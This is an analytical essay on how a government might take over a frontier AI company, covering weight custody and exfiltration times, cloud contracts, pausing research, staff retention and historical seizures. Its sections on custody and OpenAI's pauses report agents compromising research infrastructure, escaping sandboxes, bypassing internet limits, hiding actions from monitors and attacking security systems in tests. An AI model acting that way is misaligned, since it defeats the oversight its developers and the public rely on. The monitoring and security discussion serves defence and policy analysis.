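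Officials should first copy the logs to a place where nobody at the company can alter them, since they may be the only record of who opened the weights in the preceding weeks. They should then block large outgoing transfers, and only after that restrict the administrators' accounts. The accounts should be restricted at every cloud provider within the same few minutes, because an administrator who saw one account close could otherwise use another.

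Changing every password at once would be a mistake, because programs use them too. A training run, for example, fails when the stored credentials it uses to reach its data stop working. A safer first step would be to require a second person's approval for copying weights, deleting files or granting access, and to leave other permissions unchanged for the night.

Over the next few days, engineers could replace the credentials in batches and search for copies of the weights that nobody had listed. Popular models have many copies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and presumably run it on their own machines. The hypothetical company's best model is easier to contain because the company has never released it. It may exist only on a few clusters, in backups and wherever researchers have put it for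 testing. Within a few weeks, officials could cut the number of copies to two or three and the number of people with access to a few dozen.

### How fast a copy could leave

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so suppose this one has 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the file takes up 6 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, would take 80 minutes. It would take eight minutes at 100 gigabits per second and a little over 13 hours at 1 gigabit. Real transfers run below the rated speed, but even at a quarter of that speed the 10-gigabit link would finish in under six hours.

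A full training checkpoint is larger, because it also contains running averages that the training software uses to adjust each parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, it comes to 42 terabytes, which would take more than nine hours to transfer over the 10-gigabit link. A thief could save time by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, which would reduce the file to 1.5 terabytes with some loss of quality.

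Given these figures, a simple defence could be to limit how fast the machines that store the unreleased model can send data out. At a combined 20 megabits per second, the 6-terabyte file would take four weeks to transfer. Researchers would find the limit annoying, but customers wouldn't notice, because those machines don't serve them. The limit wouldn't stop someone with physical access from copying the file onto a drive.

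The ability to train a successor takes much longer to transfer. A few dozen of the newest chips have enough memory to hold the model, but a leading company trains and serves its models on clusters like Colossus 1. This SpaceX data centre, which Anthropic rents in full, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws over 300 megawatts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it.

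The methods are also harder for a government to collect than the file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that they are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a thief can pick up some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory, expects that officials could hand a working data centre to another company within weeks if that company can run it. Improvements tied to one model's design would be harder to transfer, and officials can't seize what staff know but have never written down.

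A thief with only the weights file would have the same trouble building a successor. But this model already does much of its company's research, so a stolen copy would help the thief's researchers. The first few hours therefore matter more than they would with an ordinary product.

### How long state-grade protection takes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines the five security levels that Belfield uses. Levels 1 to 3 cover attackers from amateurs to criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations. A model important enough to make Washington seize a company would also be a top priority for foreign intelligence services, so level 5 is the relevant level.

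Nobody can reach level 5 security in weeks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May, adapts the catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use into a detailed standard for level 5. The June update has 43 controls and aims for this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and workforce, because companies have to plan these years ahead. A government that took over the company in December 2026 would be one to three years away from the protection it wanted, even if work was already on schedule.

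Money and urgency could somewhat shorten the time needed to reach security level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there, partly because AI is making less wealthy attackers more dangerous. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains that level 5 covers physical security, insiders and supply chains as well as hacking. Adding guards does not fix a hidden flaw in a chip. Moving the weights to a government vault would protect only a spare copy, because the model has to be on the research cluster to do any research.

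In the first weeks, the government could mainly reduce the weights' exposure to theft. It could reduce the number of copies, people with access and internet connections, and assign counter-intelligence officers to review the staff list. If fear of theft was the main reason for the seizure, officials should be able to say which of these measures the company had refused to take.

### Who owns the computers

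The company probably owns few of the machines it depends on. Anthropic's listing documents show this arrangement most clearly. The table lists its main suppliers, from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Much of this capacity is not yet available, and several amounts are maximums or minimums.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic can leave early |
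|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Amazon Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
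| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | On serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | On missed targets or serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | For most of it, if Lambda can't secure its site in time; otherwise on breach or missed milestones |

Infobae reports that even Anthropic's own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct, relies on partners who find the land, power and buildings and lease the capacity to it. At a single site, one firm can own the building, another the chips and a third the debt. Broadcom's notes, for example, fund the rent on Anthropic's chips, according to Rijo.

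OpenAI also rents most of its computing power. In late 2025 it committed to spending $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and reportedly about $300 billion with Oracle, each over several years. At its best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the campus and Oracle operates the computers that OpenAI uses. The parent groups of Google DeepMind and the former xAI, now part of SpaceX, have their own data centres.

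A takeover could disturb these contracts. Many commercial contracts contain a change-of-control clause, which lets one side leave or demand new terms if the other gets a new owner. Other clauses forbid a customer to transfer the contract without consent, or treat a seizure as a default. Tom's Hardware mentions no such clause in its account of Anthropic's exit terms, but officials would need to read the contracts themselves, including the loan agreements. They could avoid triggering some of these clauses by replacing the management without taking the shares, though this might still trigger a clause that defines control as the power to appoint directors.

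SpaceX wouldn't need a clause of this kind, because either side can end its contracts on 90 days' notice after their initial periods. The earliest exits fall between April and June 2027. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, so SpaceX has good reason to stay. But SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, and Elon Musk has said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), which appeared before the public filing, estimates that an emergency move off these clusters would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

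Some of the other capacity depends on suppliers who haven't yet raised the money or finished the buildings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments, of which Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion to fall due by the end of September 2027. A seizure that frightened the suppliers' lenders would therefore reduce computing power mostly from late 2027 onwards, and little in the first weeks.

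Customers could react to a takeover sooner than suppliers, and some might start leaving on the first day. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound to its suppliers.

### Orders for the cloud firms

Since the machines belong to others, some of the most important orders on the first night would go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller providers. Each would need its own legal basis. Officials would want the providers to

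- preserve their own logs and backups, and refuse any request to delete them;
- reject instructions from the old administrators and accept them from named new ones;
- block bulk transfers out of the company's accounts;
- list every copy of the weights they hold, including copies for resale;
- keep the machines running, and not let the chips to anyone else;
- cut off a named cluster from the network, or from power, when told to.

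The last of these gives officials a way to stop the research even if everyone at the AI company refuses to help, but it is imprecise. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving customers and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. A cloud firm can see which chips are busy but may not know whether they are serving customers or training a new model. Only the AI company's scheduling software would show that, so officials would need its engineers to stop the research without also cutting off customers.

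If the AI company keeps the encryption keys to its stored weights, a cloud provider can isolate or destroy the files but can't hand over a readable copy. Officials should therefore have the keys before they rely on the provider.

The large cloud firms also have their own interests. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and both sell competing models. Google's engineers would be helping to take custody of a rival's best models. The orders should let providers lock and preserve the files but not open them, and someone outside those firms should check that they comply.

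If some of the company's models run on computers abroad, a takeover also involves the host government. OpenAI serves models from the United Arab Emirates, one of three regions it offers, along with the United States and Europe, according to the technology site tbreak. In August 2026 the Emirati region was still running GPT-5.2 and didn't support the newer GPT-5.6 models, so the newest weights were probably not there. American administrators can remove a model from a foreign machine remotely. But if the host government learned of the takeover before they did, it could order the local operator to keep the machines running and cut the remote connection. A running model holds its weights in memory in usable form, so withdrawing the keys at that point might be too late. Some suppliers are also foreign. Nscale is British, and Washington would do better to call the British government in the first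 hours than to send the company an order it might have reason to contest.

### Halting, freezing or continuing

When officials took over, a training run might be half finished, thousands of agents would be writing code and starting experiments, and customers would be using the released models. Officials could halt all this activity, let existing work continue but forbid any changes, or let everything continue under supervision.

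Halting a training run does limited damage because the software saves checkpoints at intervals, and engineers lose only the work since the last one. The larger cost is idle hardware. At full delivery, the SpaceX capacity alone would cost about $100 million a day whether anyone used it or not. Agents are harder to halt cleanly. An agent that stops partway through changing a system may leave it half changed, and the engineer who assigned the job may not know how far it got.

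A freeze is riskier than it looks, because large computer systems adjust themselves constantly and a pause in one part can cause trouble in another. In one outage OpenAI has described, a safety mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computing capacity to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes took effect at once, removing many of the machines from service and disrupting several models for about 30 minutes. That accident was minor, and the engineers understood the system. Officials who froze a whole company for a week would probably cause worse disruption when they lifted the freeze, unless someone cleared the queues first.

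Continuing the research keeps the lead over rivals and attracts the least attention abroad, and staff would find it the easiest option to accept. It also makes the government responsible for a model nobody has finished testing and for whatever the research produces in the meantime.

Officials have little reason to interrupt the released models and could simply forbid new versions. In Anthropic's case, nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year on these models. Officials could stop the training run at its next checkpoint. Agents that can change code, permissions or other systems should also stop, after a few minutes to finish or undo what they are doing. Agents without such access could carry on, especially if they are testing the new model's safety.

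### What OpenAI's pauses show about speed

OpenAI stopped and restarted its own research twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. This is the best available evidence of how quickly the people who built the systems can do so when they are willing.

The first pause followed the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that day it shut down the service that provided isolated environments for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused its most advanced models in the research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored a limited, safer way of running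 code fairly soon, then examined each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume.

For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In mid-August, a significant amount of work on its Astra model still had to be moved to more secure systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the July shutdown. Some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

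Stopping one kind of work at a company leaves its other work running. OpenAI noted in September that the pause "did not halt all research". A government that wanted a full halt would have to name every kind of work that had to stop and then check what the company was running on its chips.

The second pause shows how a stop can fail. After July, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff should pause suspicious activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is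 long enough to copy the 6-terabyte file in the earlier example almost twice.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It abandoned the affected model. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its own systems, and it repaired the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training the other models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

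A company can therefore decide to stop within a day, carry out a particular stop within hours, and restart most of its work in two to six weeks. Officials should treat these times as close to the best case, because OpenAI's engineers knew the systems, agreed with the aim and wanted to get back to work. New managers with a resentful staff could probably give the order just as quickly, but would take longer to carry it out and restart work. At a multiplier of 6, an eleven-day pause would set the hypothetical company back about two months of ordinary progress, which is acceptable if officials use the time to find out what the model can do.

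### How custody could fail

The first signs of a missed copy would probably be in the records. Engineers would look for large reads of the weights that match no known job, storage that nobody claims, and chips that are busy without a listed task. They can also compute a digital fingerprint of each weights file and search every storage system for a match. Compressing or converting a file changes its fingerprint, so they also have to check any unexplained file of the right size. If a copy has already gone abroad, the first sign may be a foreign service that answers much as the model does, perhaps months later.

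Officials may lock out an administrator whose account kept a system running. Jobs then start to fail as their credentials expire, alerts go unanswered, and nobody left in the building can restart the service. An administrator may also keep a way back in. Signs of this would include new accounts that nobody requested, logins at odd hours, and changes to the logging itself. Officials can reduce both risks by keeping the old administrators on duty for the first week, each paired with a government engineer, and by testing each replacement account before closing the original.

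The hardest failure to detect is a model that acts on its own. Agents use credentials as people do, so revoking staff passwords doesn't remove the agents' access. In OpenAI's tests before the October restart, agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

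Signs of such behaviour would include activity after engineers had ended a job, gaps in the logs, and network traffic that appears in the cloud provider's records but not the company's. Officials could also set traps, as OpenAI did when it gave its models very hard tasks and left surrounding security systems open to attack to see whether they would cheat. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access those systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A clean result is encouraging but not conclusive, since a capable model may recognize a test.

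Checking has become harder because the companies increasingly use AI for it. OpenAI's monitoring consists largely of automated investigators, which use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor, and the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. At the hypothetical company, the suspect model has written nearly all the recent code, perhaps including the monitoring software. Officials would need an independent monitor, built on an older model or another company's, and would have to compare its findings with network logs that the suspect model has no permission to change.

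## Keeping the people who know how it works

The government would need the company's engineers to search for hidden copies of the weights and restart a halted training run, but it has no lawful way to stop them from resigning. If they left, it could control every chip and still not know why recent experiments had failed. Rivals would start recruiting the staff as soon as the news broke, so officials would need a retention offer ready on the first day.

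### What the law allows

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished slavery and forbids "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect made it a crime for a farm worker to take an advance on his wages and then quit. A state may make someone who breaks an employment contract pay damages, but it may not threaten punishment to force the person to do the work. Under ordinary contract law, judges also refuse to order anyone to perform a job. Most American technology staff are not employed for a fixed term and can leave without notice.

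Conscription is the main exception. In May 1946 President Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railway workers into the Army. The House agreed the same day, 306 to 13, but the strike ended and the Senate removed the power from the bill. Drafting AI researchers would also require a new law, and they could still work slowly once drafted.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, treats almost all agreements not to join a competitor as unenforceable. It makes an exception for owners who sell their whole stake in a business, so founders who sold willingly could make a binding promise not to compete. The exception would hardly help after a seizure, because nobody would have agreed to sell. Congress could override California law with a federal ban on joining rivals, which would keep researchers away from competitors without forcing them to work for the government. Officials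 might instead ask other laboratories not to hire the researchers, but no-hire agreements ordinarily break antitrust law, as the Justice Department told Apple, Google and four other firms in 2010.

Secrecy duties continue after someone resigns. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can forbid former employees to use a company's secrets but can't keep them out of a new job merely because of what they know. Once the government controlled the research, it could classify the work, and anyone who disclosed it could go to prison. But staff without a security clearance, who might include the people who invented the methods, could no longer lawfully read it.

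### How a seized company could decline

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, gives the fullest argument that coercion would defeat itself. It is a thought experiment in which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic escalates step by step, and it contains no measurements of how staff behave.

The essay assumes that the government can change any law that gets in its way and that there is no fixed recipe for building a leading model. Researchers guess at settings, trust that trends will continue and sometimes get excellent results that nobody can explain. The few people who are good at this are expensive and hard to replace. jhallard suggests that a researcher in the top 1 percent may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th percentile. Meta hired some of these people from rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but still hadn't caught up when the essay appeared.

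In the story, the Pentagon first forces the company to supply an existing model without contractual limits. That model is out of date within months, so the Pentagon demands the newest one. The new model refuses some military and surveillance tasks because of how the company trained it. After a court fight, the company has to train a version that doesn't refuse.

The staff stay, but they stop working late, write more cautious messages and document everything to protect themselves, and the new version takes twice as long as it should. Over the next month, three or four important people resign, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as their developers intend, because they have strong convictions and enough money to leave. Managers have to reorganize the teams, and newcomers inherit fragile systems that only the departed staff understood. Work unrelated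 to the Pentagon also slows down.

Investors then price in political risk. The company has promised to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that it can keep raising money, and now it can't. The government guarantees the debts to prevent a wider crash. In return, it takes board seats and adds classified work, which divides the staff into those with clearances and those without. The shares fall, so employees who came for the money leave as well. Customers gradually leave too, so the company loses usage data that helped train the next model, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

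Only some of this would apply to an emergency takeover. The financial spiral takes many months and depends on private investors, whereas a government that had seized the hypothetical company could pay the computing bills itself. But work could slow and people could start resigning in the first week. At a multiplier of 6, a month at half speed would lose three months of ordinary progress. That loss would be serious if the government were trying to stay ahead of China, but would matter much less if it wanted to slow the research down.

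The essay also considers an outcome in which talent and money move abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a whole company is unlikely to leave, since Washington would probably block it. Individual researchers can leave much more easily, but they would need a foreign employer with enough chips for their work.

### When AI does the work of the staff

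jhallard also gives the best reason to doubt this story. The laboratories are trying to automate as much of their research as they can, and as they succeed, the staff lose their power to resist. Two hundred irreplaceable researchers are hard to coerce. Fifteen executives who oversee a mostly automated laboratory are easier, because governments can replace executives, sue them or put officials on the board above them. The essay leaves open whether the judgement of the last 50 people in the building will prove impossible to automate. On this view, a government that waits may eventually get control without destroying what it wanted. Waiting has a different cost in an emergency, when the research the government is worried about continues in the meantime.

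A simple calculation can compare the two arguments. Suppose people's decisions and repairs take up a share *h* of a research project's time, and work by agents and chips takes up the rest. If a fraction *r* of the staff stays and divides the departed employees' work evenly, the project takes (1 − *h*) + *h*/*r* times as long. With half the staff gone and *h* at 20 percent, it takes 1.2 times as long, and the hypothetical company's multiplier falls from 6 to 5. With *h* at 80 percent, it takes 1.8 times as long, and the multiplier falls to about 3.3. The formula treats staff as interchangeable, so it understates the damage if the best people leave first.

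At the hypothetical company, where the model proposes and runs most experiments, the smaller loss of speed seems more likely. Agents also leave transcripts, so more of what engineers used to keep in their heads is written down. But the people who remain would matter more for safety, because few others could tell whether the model's results are sound or its monitoring software is trustworthy. A government could therefore lose half the researchers with hardly any slowdown, but understand much less about what it was running. Real companies had not automated as much of their research by the autumn of 2026. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, always with some human involvement, so jhallard's warning about departures still fits real companies better than the counter-argument does.

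### What staff have done so far

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and brought him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

The letter shows how quickly the staff of an AI company can organize, but they risked little by signing it. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, it said that signers "may choose to resign", and Microsoft had already promised jobs to anyone who left. The staff were also defending a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares. A government that kept the existing managers would give the staff less to unite against, while one that dismissed the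 chief executive on the first night would risk the same reaction. Other companies would certainly try to recruit them. On the Monday after Altman's dismissal, the head of Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to his start-up, Inflection. Four months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, so a whole team can leave at once when a rich employer is ready to hire it.

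During the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, many employees of other AI companies signed protests, but few resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees urged their own managers to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. More than 30 signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The only person Nolan names as having resigned is Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and thought the company had agreed to its Pentagon deal with too little deliberation.

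Google's managers found that they could ignore a protest by hundreds of the company's AI researchers. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that the researchers had asked Google to stay out of classified work, and Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon that same week. DeepMind staff in London then asked for union recognition, which would cover about 1,000 people. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees say that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their bargaining power since 2018, when a staff revolt made Google give up a Pentagon drone project. The union's 98 percent vote came only from its own members, so it is weak evidence of what other staff think. The union's campaign includes "research strikes", in which employees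 keep their jobs but abstain from work on products such as Gemini. A state manager would find these strikes harder to deal with than a few resignations.

These protests concerned contracts, while a seizure would affect every employee directly. Ordinary company takeovers give a rough idea of what to expect. The management scholar J. Daniel Kim found that about a third of the employees of acquired American start-ups left within a year, compared with about 12 percent of similar people the buyers had hired in the usual way. Like the acquired employees, the staff of a seized laboratory would not have chosen their new employer. Past state seizures offer less guidance, because coal miners and steelworkers had no rival firms offering them millions. In 1952 the steelworkers worked while the government held the mills and went on strike when it returned them, because they hoped for a better wage from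 Truman than from the owners.

### Foreign staff and security clearances

A government that admitted only American citizens would lose a large part of the staff. According to Lawfare, roughly 70 percent of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers were born outside the United States, though many have since become citizens. None of the frontier companies publishes its own figure. The restriction would also affect future recruits. According to Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, seven in ten full-time graduate students in AI and related subjects at American universities are foreign.

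Many of the best researchers come from China, the country whose spies the government would fear most. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes the industry's dependence on these researchers and its fear of leaks, which it says has some basis. Excluding all of them would be a crude way to reduce that risk, since insiders of any nationality can be disloyal.

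The US government has not settled on a policy for foreign staff at AI companies. The June 2026 export order shut out even Anthropic's foreign employees. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relays a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all the laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. But a week before the order, the president had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies in a memorandum to help willing companies with vetting. If the government wanted the staff to stay, help with vetting would be more useful than a ban.

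Security clearances are slow even for citizens. ClearanceJobs reports the latest averages for employees of defence contractors.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At a multiplier of 6, the hypothetical company would make four years of ordinary progress in the 243 days it takes to clear someone for Top Secret work. An official at the clearance agency said it wants AI to make small decisions and pass them up to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even if AI reduced the investigation to zero days, the other two stages would still take 146 days.

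Most people don't wait that long to start work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people in federal vetting start on a preliminary decision, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Moving someone with an existing clearance within the Pentagon takes up to two days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access* (1998), agencies can grant temporary access before an investigation ends and withdraw it at any time. In January 2025 Trump authorized interim Top Secret access of up to six months for new White House staff, and he could do the same for a list of researchers in one evening.

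Temporary access can outlast its purpose, though. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* recounts a report that one of Trump's closest aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process. Interim access also doesn't help most foreign staff, because non-citizens can't get an ordinary clearance, only a rare limited authorization that goes no higher than Secret. Nobody at a contractor may see classified material until the government has also cleared the company.

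The easiest solution would be to classify very little at first. The researchers already have access to the weights, so making them wait for a clearance would only protect what they could already have copied. Officials could begin with quick checks on everyone who can read or move the weights, keep secret intelligence in a separate room for a few cleared managers, and leave the company's own research unclassified but under strict access rules.

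### Who would employ them

Federal employment would be the worst choice for most of these people. The general pay scale stops at about $197,000 in 2026, while Brookings reports packages of $5 million or more a year for standout AI researchers. Agencies can request a higher "critical pay" rate of up to about $253,000, or more with the president's written approval. Some federal bodies are exempt from the scale. One of them, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a government-owned power company that has paid its chief executive around $10 million in a year. Congress could create a similar exemption, but ordinary federal jobs are also closed to most non-citizens.

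The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos has employed its staff through a contractor since 1943. The Army first planned to make the scientists officers, but several of the physicists it wanted, including Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, objected, and the University of California became the employer instead. Today the government owns the site and equipment, and a contractor, Triad National Security, employs the staff. The Energy Department sets the work, reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee. Staff are therefore not on the federal pay scale, though the government generally won't reimburse a contractor for more than about $670,000 of one person's annual pay. Agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need.

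Setting up a laboratory of this kind takes longer than an emergency allows. When Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, the handover came almost five months after the contract was awarded, and the bidding had taken place before that. Most of the staff kept their jobs under the new contractor, so the arrangement can survive a change of management. It suits an AI company less well in one respect, because the government would first have to buy or lease the computers.

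Under the remaining arrangement, the company stays the employer and a state manager takes over the powers of its board. Salaries arrive on the usual day, and work visas tied to the company remain valid. Staff would notice little on the first morning except new access rules, a considerable advantage when officials need their help that day.

| | Federal employees | Contractor-run laboratory | Same employer, state manager |
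|---|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Months, with new pay rules | Several months or more | Days, once the law allows it |
| Pay | About $197,000, with exceptions | About $670,000 reimbursed, with exceptions | As before, unless Congress limits it |
| Foreign staff | Mostly excluded | Can do unclassified work | Keep their jobs and visas |
| Shares | None | None | Keep them, at an uncertain price |
| Main weakness | Most key people could earn far more elsewhere | Needs a willing contractor and a long contract | Staff may stay loyal to the old managers |

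Keeping staff with their current employer is the best choice for the first weeks. If the state later decided to keep the laboratory, the company could become the contractor, and staff would not have to change employers. Political pressure to limit pay would grow over time. Congress capped the salaries of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's chief executives at $600,000 in 2015, seven years into their conservatorship.

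### What a retention offer would cost

Suppose officials and team leaders agree on the 300 people the company most needs to keep. If each earns $5 million a year, paying them for a year would cost $1.5 billion. A bonus of another year's pay for staying twelve months would double that to $3 billion. If average pay were $20 million, because many hold valuable share awards, the total would be $12 billion.

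If Anthropic's shares fell by 30 percent, the loss would be about $525 billion, far more than either offer would cost. The $3 billion offer would be worth making if it lowered the chance of such a loss by 0.6 percentage points, and the $12 billion offer if it lowered it by 2.3 points. The $3 billion offer would also cost the same as about a month of idle machines, counting only Anthropic's SpaceX capacity at full delivery. Under the rule in *Kimball Laundry*, however, the owners might bear most of a fall in value during a temporary seizure. The Treasury could then be tempted to offer too little, because it would be saving money at the owners' risk.

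The bonus should be paid monthly, with the largest payments in the first three months. The state needs the staff most while it is searching for copies of the weights and testing the model, and a payment a year away gives someone with a rival offer little reason to stay now. Employees who aren't on the list would need compensation too. Replacing stock awards with cash would cost over $10 billion a year at OpenAI's third-quarter rate, including the amount for people already on the list.

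Staff would also have reason to doubt that the government would pay. In March 2009 AIG, which the government then controlled, paid $165 million in promised retention bonuses to staff of the division whose losses had nearly destroyed it. The public was furious, and within days the House voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90 percent. Some employees agreed to give the money back. The Senate never passed the tax, but staff who remember the episode would want the money in an independent account before agreeing to stay. Bonuses for AI researchers would be easier to defend than AIG's were, because the researchers would not be blamed for a financial crash.

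Many of the people on the list would not stay for money alone. According to jhallard, a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and care more about the company's purpose and the problems they work on. The DeepMind staff who want a union asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A government could put both in writing on the first day, along with an end date and a ban on using the seized model for domestic surveillance. Alignment researchers might be the most willing to help if the government announced that it had come to check whether the model was safe, but they would probably be the first to leave if it wanted to remove the model's refusals. Officials would then lose the people best able to tell them what the model might do.

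Some employees would resign whatever the terms. The government could offer each of them generous pay for a month-long handover. They would record how their systems fail, name the people who can repair them, and work beside a successor until that person has restarted each system alone.

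## How fast governments have taken over companies

Governments have taken over companies in a hurry many times, and these cases show roughly how long each part of a takeover takes. Accounts usually give the date of the takeover order, but officials may not have understood what they were running until months later.

A takeover involves four events that are worth timing separately. The legal order gives officials the right to take over. Control begins when people at the company obey them. Competent direction begins when whoever is in charge understands the work well enough to decide what the company should do next. Finally, output returns to its previous level, if it fell. Orders and control have often come within days. Competent direction has usually taken much longer, unless officials left it to the existing managers.

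### Railways and war plants

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were blocking the eastern ports. A committee of railway executives had tried to coordinate the lines voluntarily, with too little success. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson ordered a takeover of the railways under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. The government took possession two days later, and Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became director general of the railways.

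Little changed at first, because the same executives kept running the same lines. McAdoo did not announce the structure of his organization until 9 February 1918. In January, coal was moving so badly that the federal fuel administrator closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days. McAdoo pooled freight cars and cut duplicate passenger trains, and the congestion eased in the spring. In May he transferred operating authority from the railway presidents to federal managers, many of whom came from the same companies. The government therefore took up to five months to provide competent direction, in an industry that changed slowly and had thousands of experienced managers.

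Congress set the terms of the railway owners' compensation on 21 March 1918, twelve weeks after the takeover. It gave them a yearly rent based on their average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners got the railways back on 1 March 1920, but officials were still settling accounts years later.

The plant seizures of the Second World War were much faster. In June 1941 a strike stopped work at the Inglewood, California, factory of North American Aviation, which built about a fifth of the country's military aircraft. On the morning of 9 June, *Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941) directed the secretary of war to take possession of the plant immediately and operate it through anyone he chose. The order left compensation for later and set no end date, saying only that the president would return the plant when he decided that private operation would meet the needs of national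 defence.

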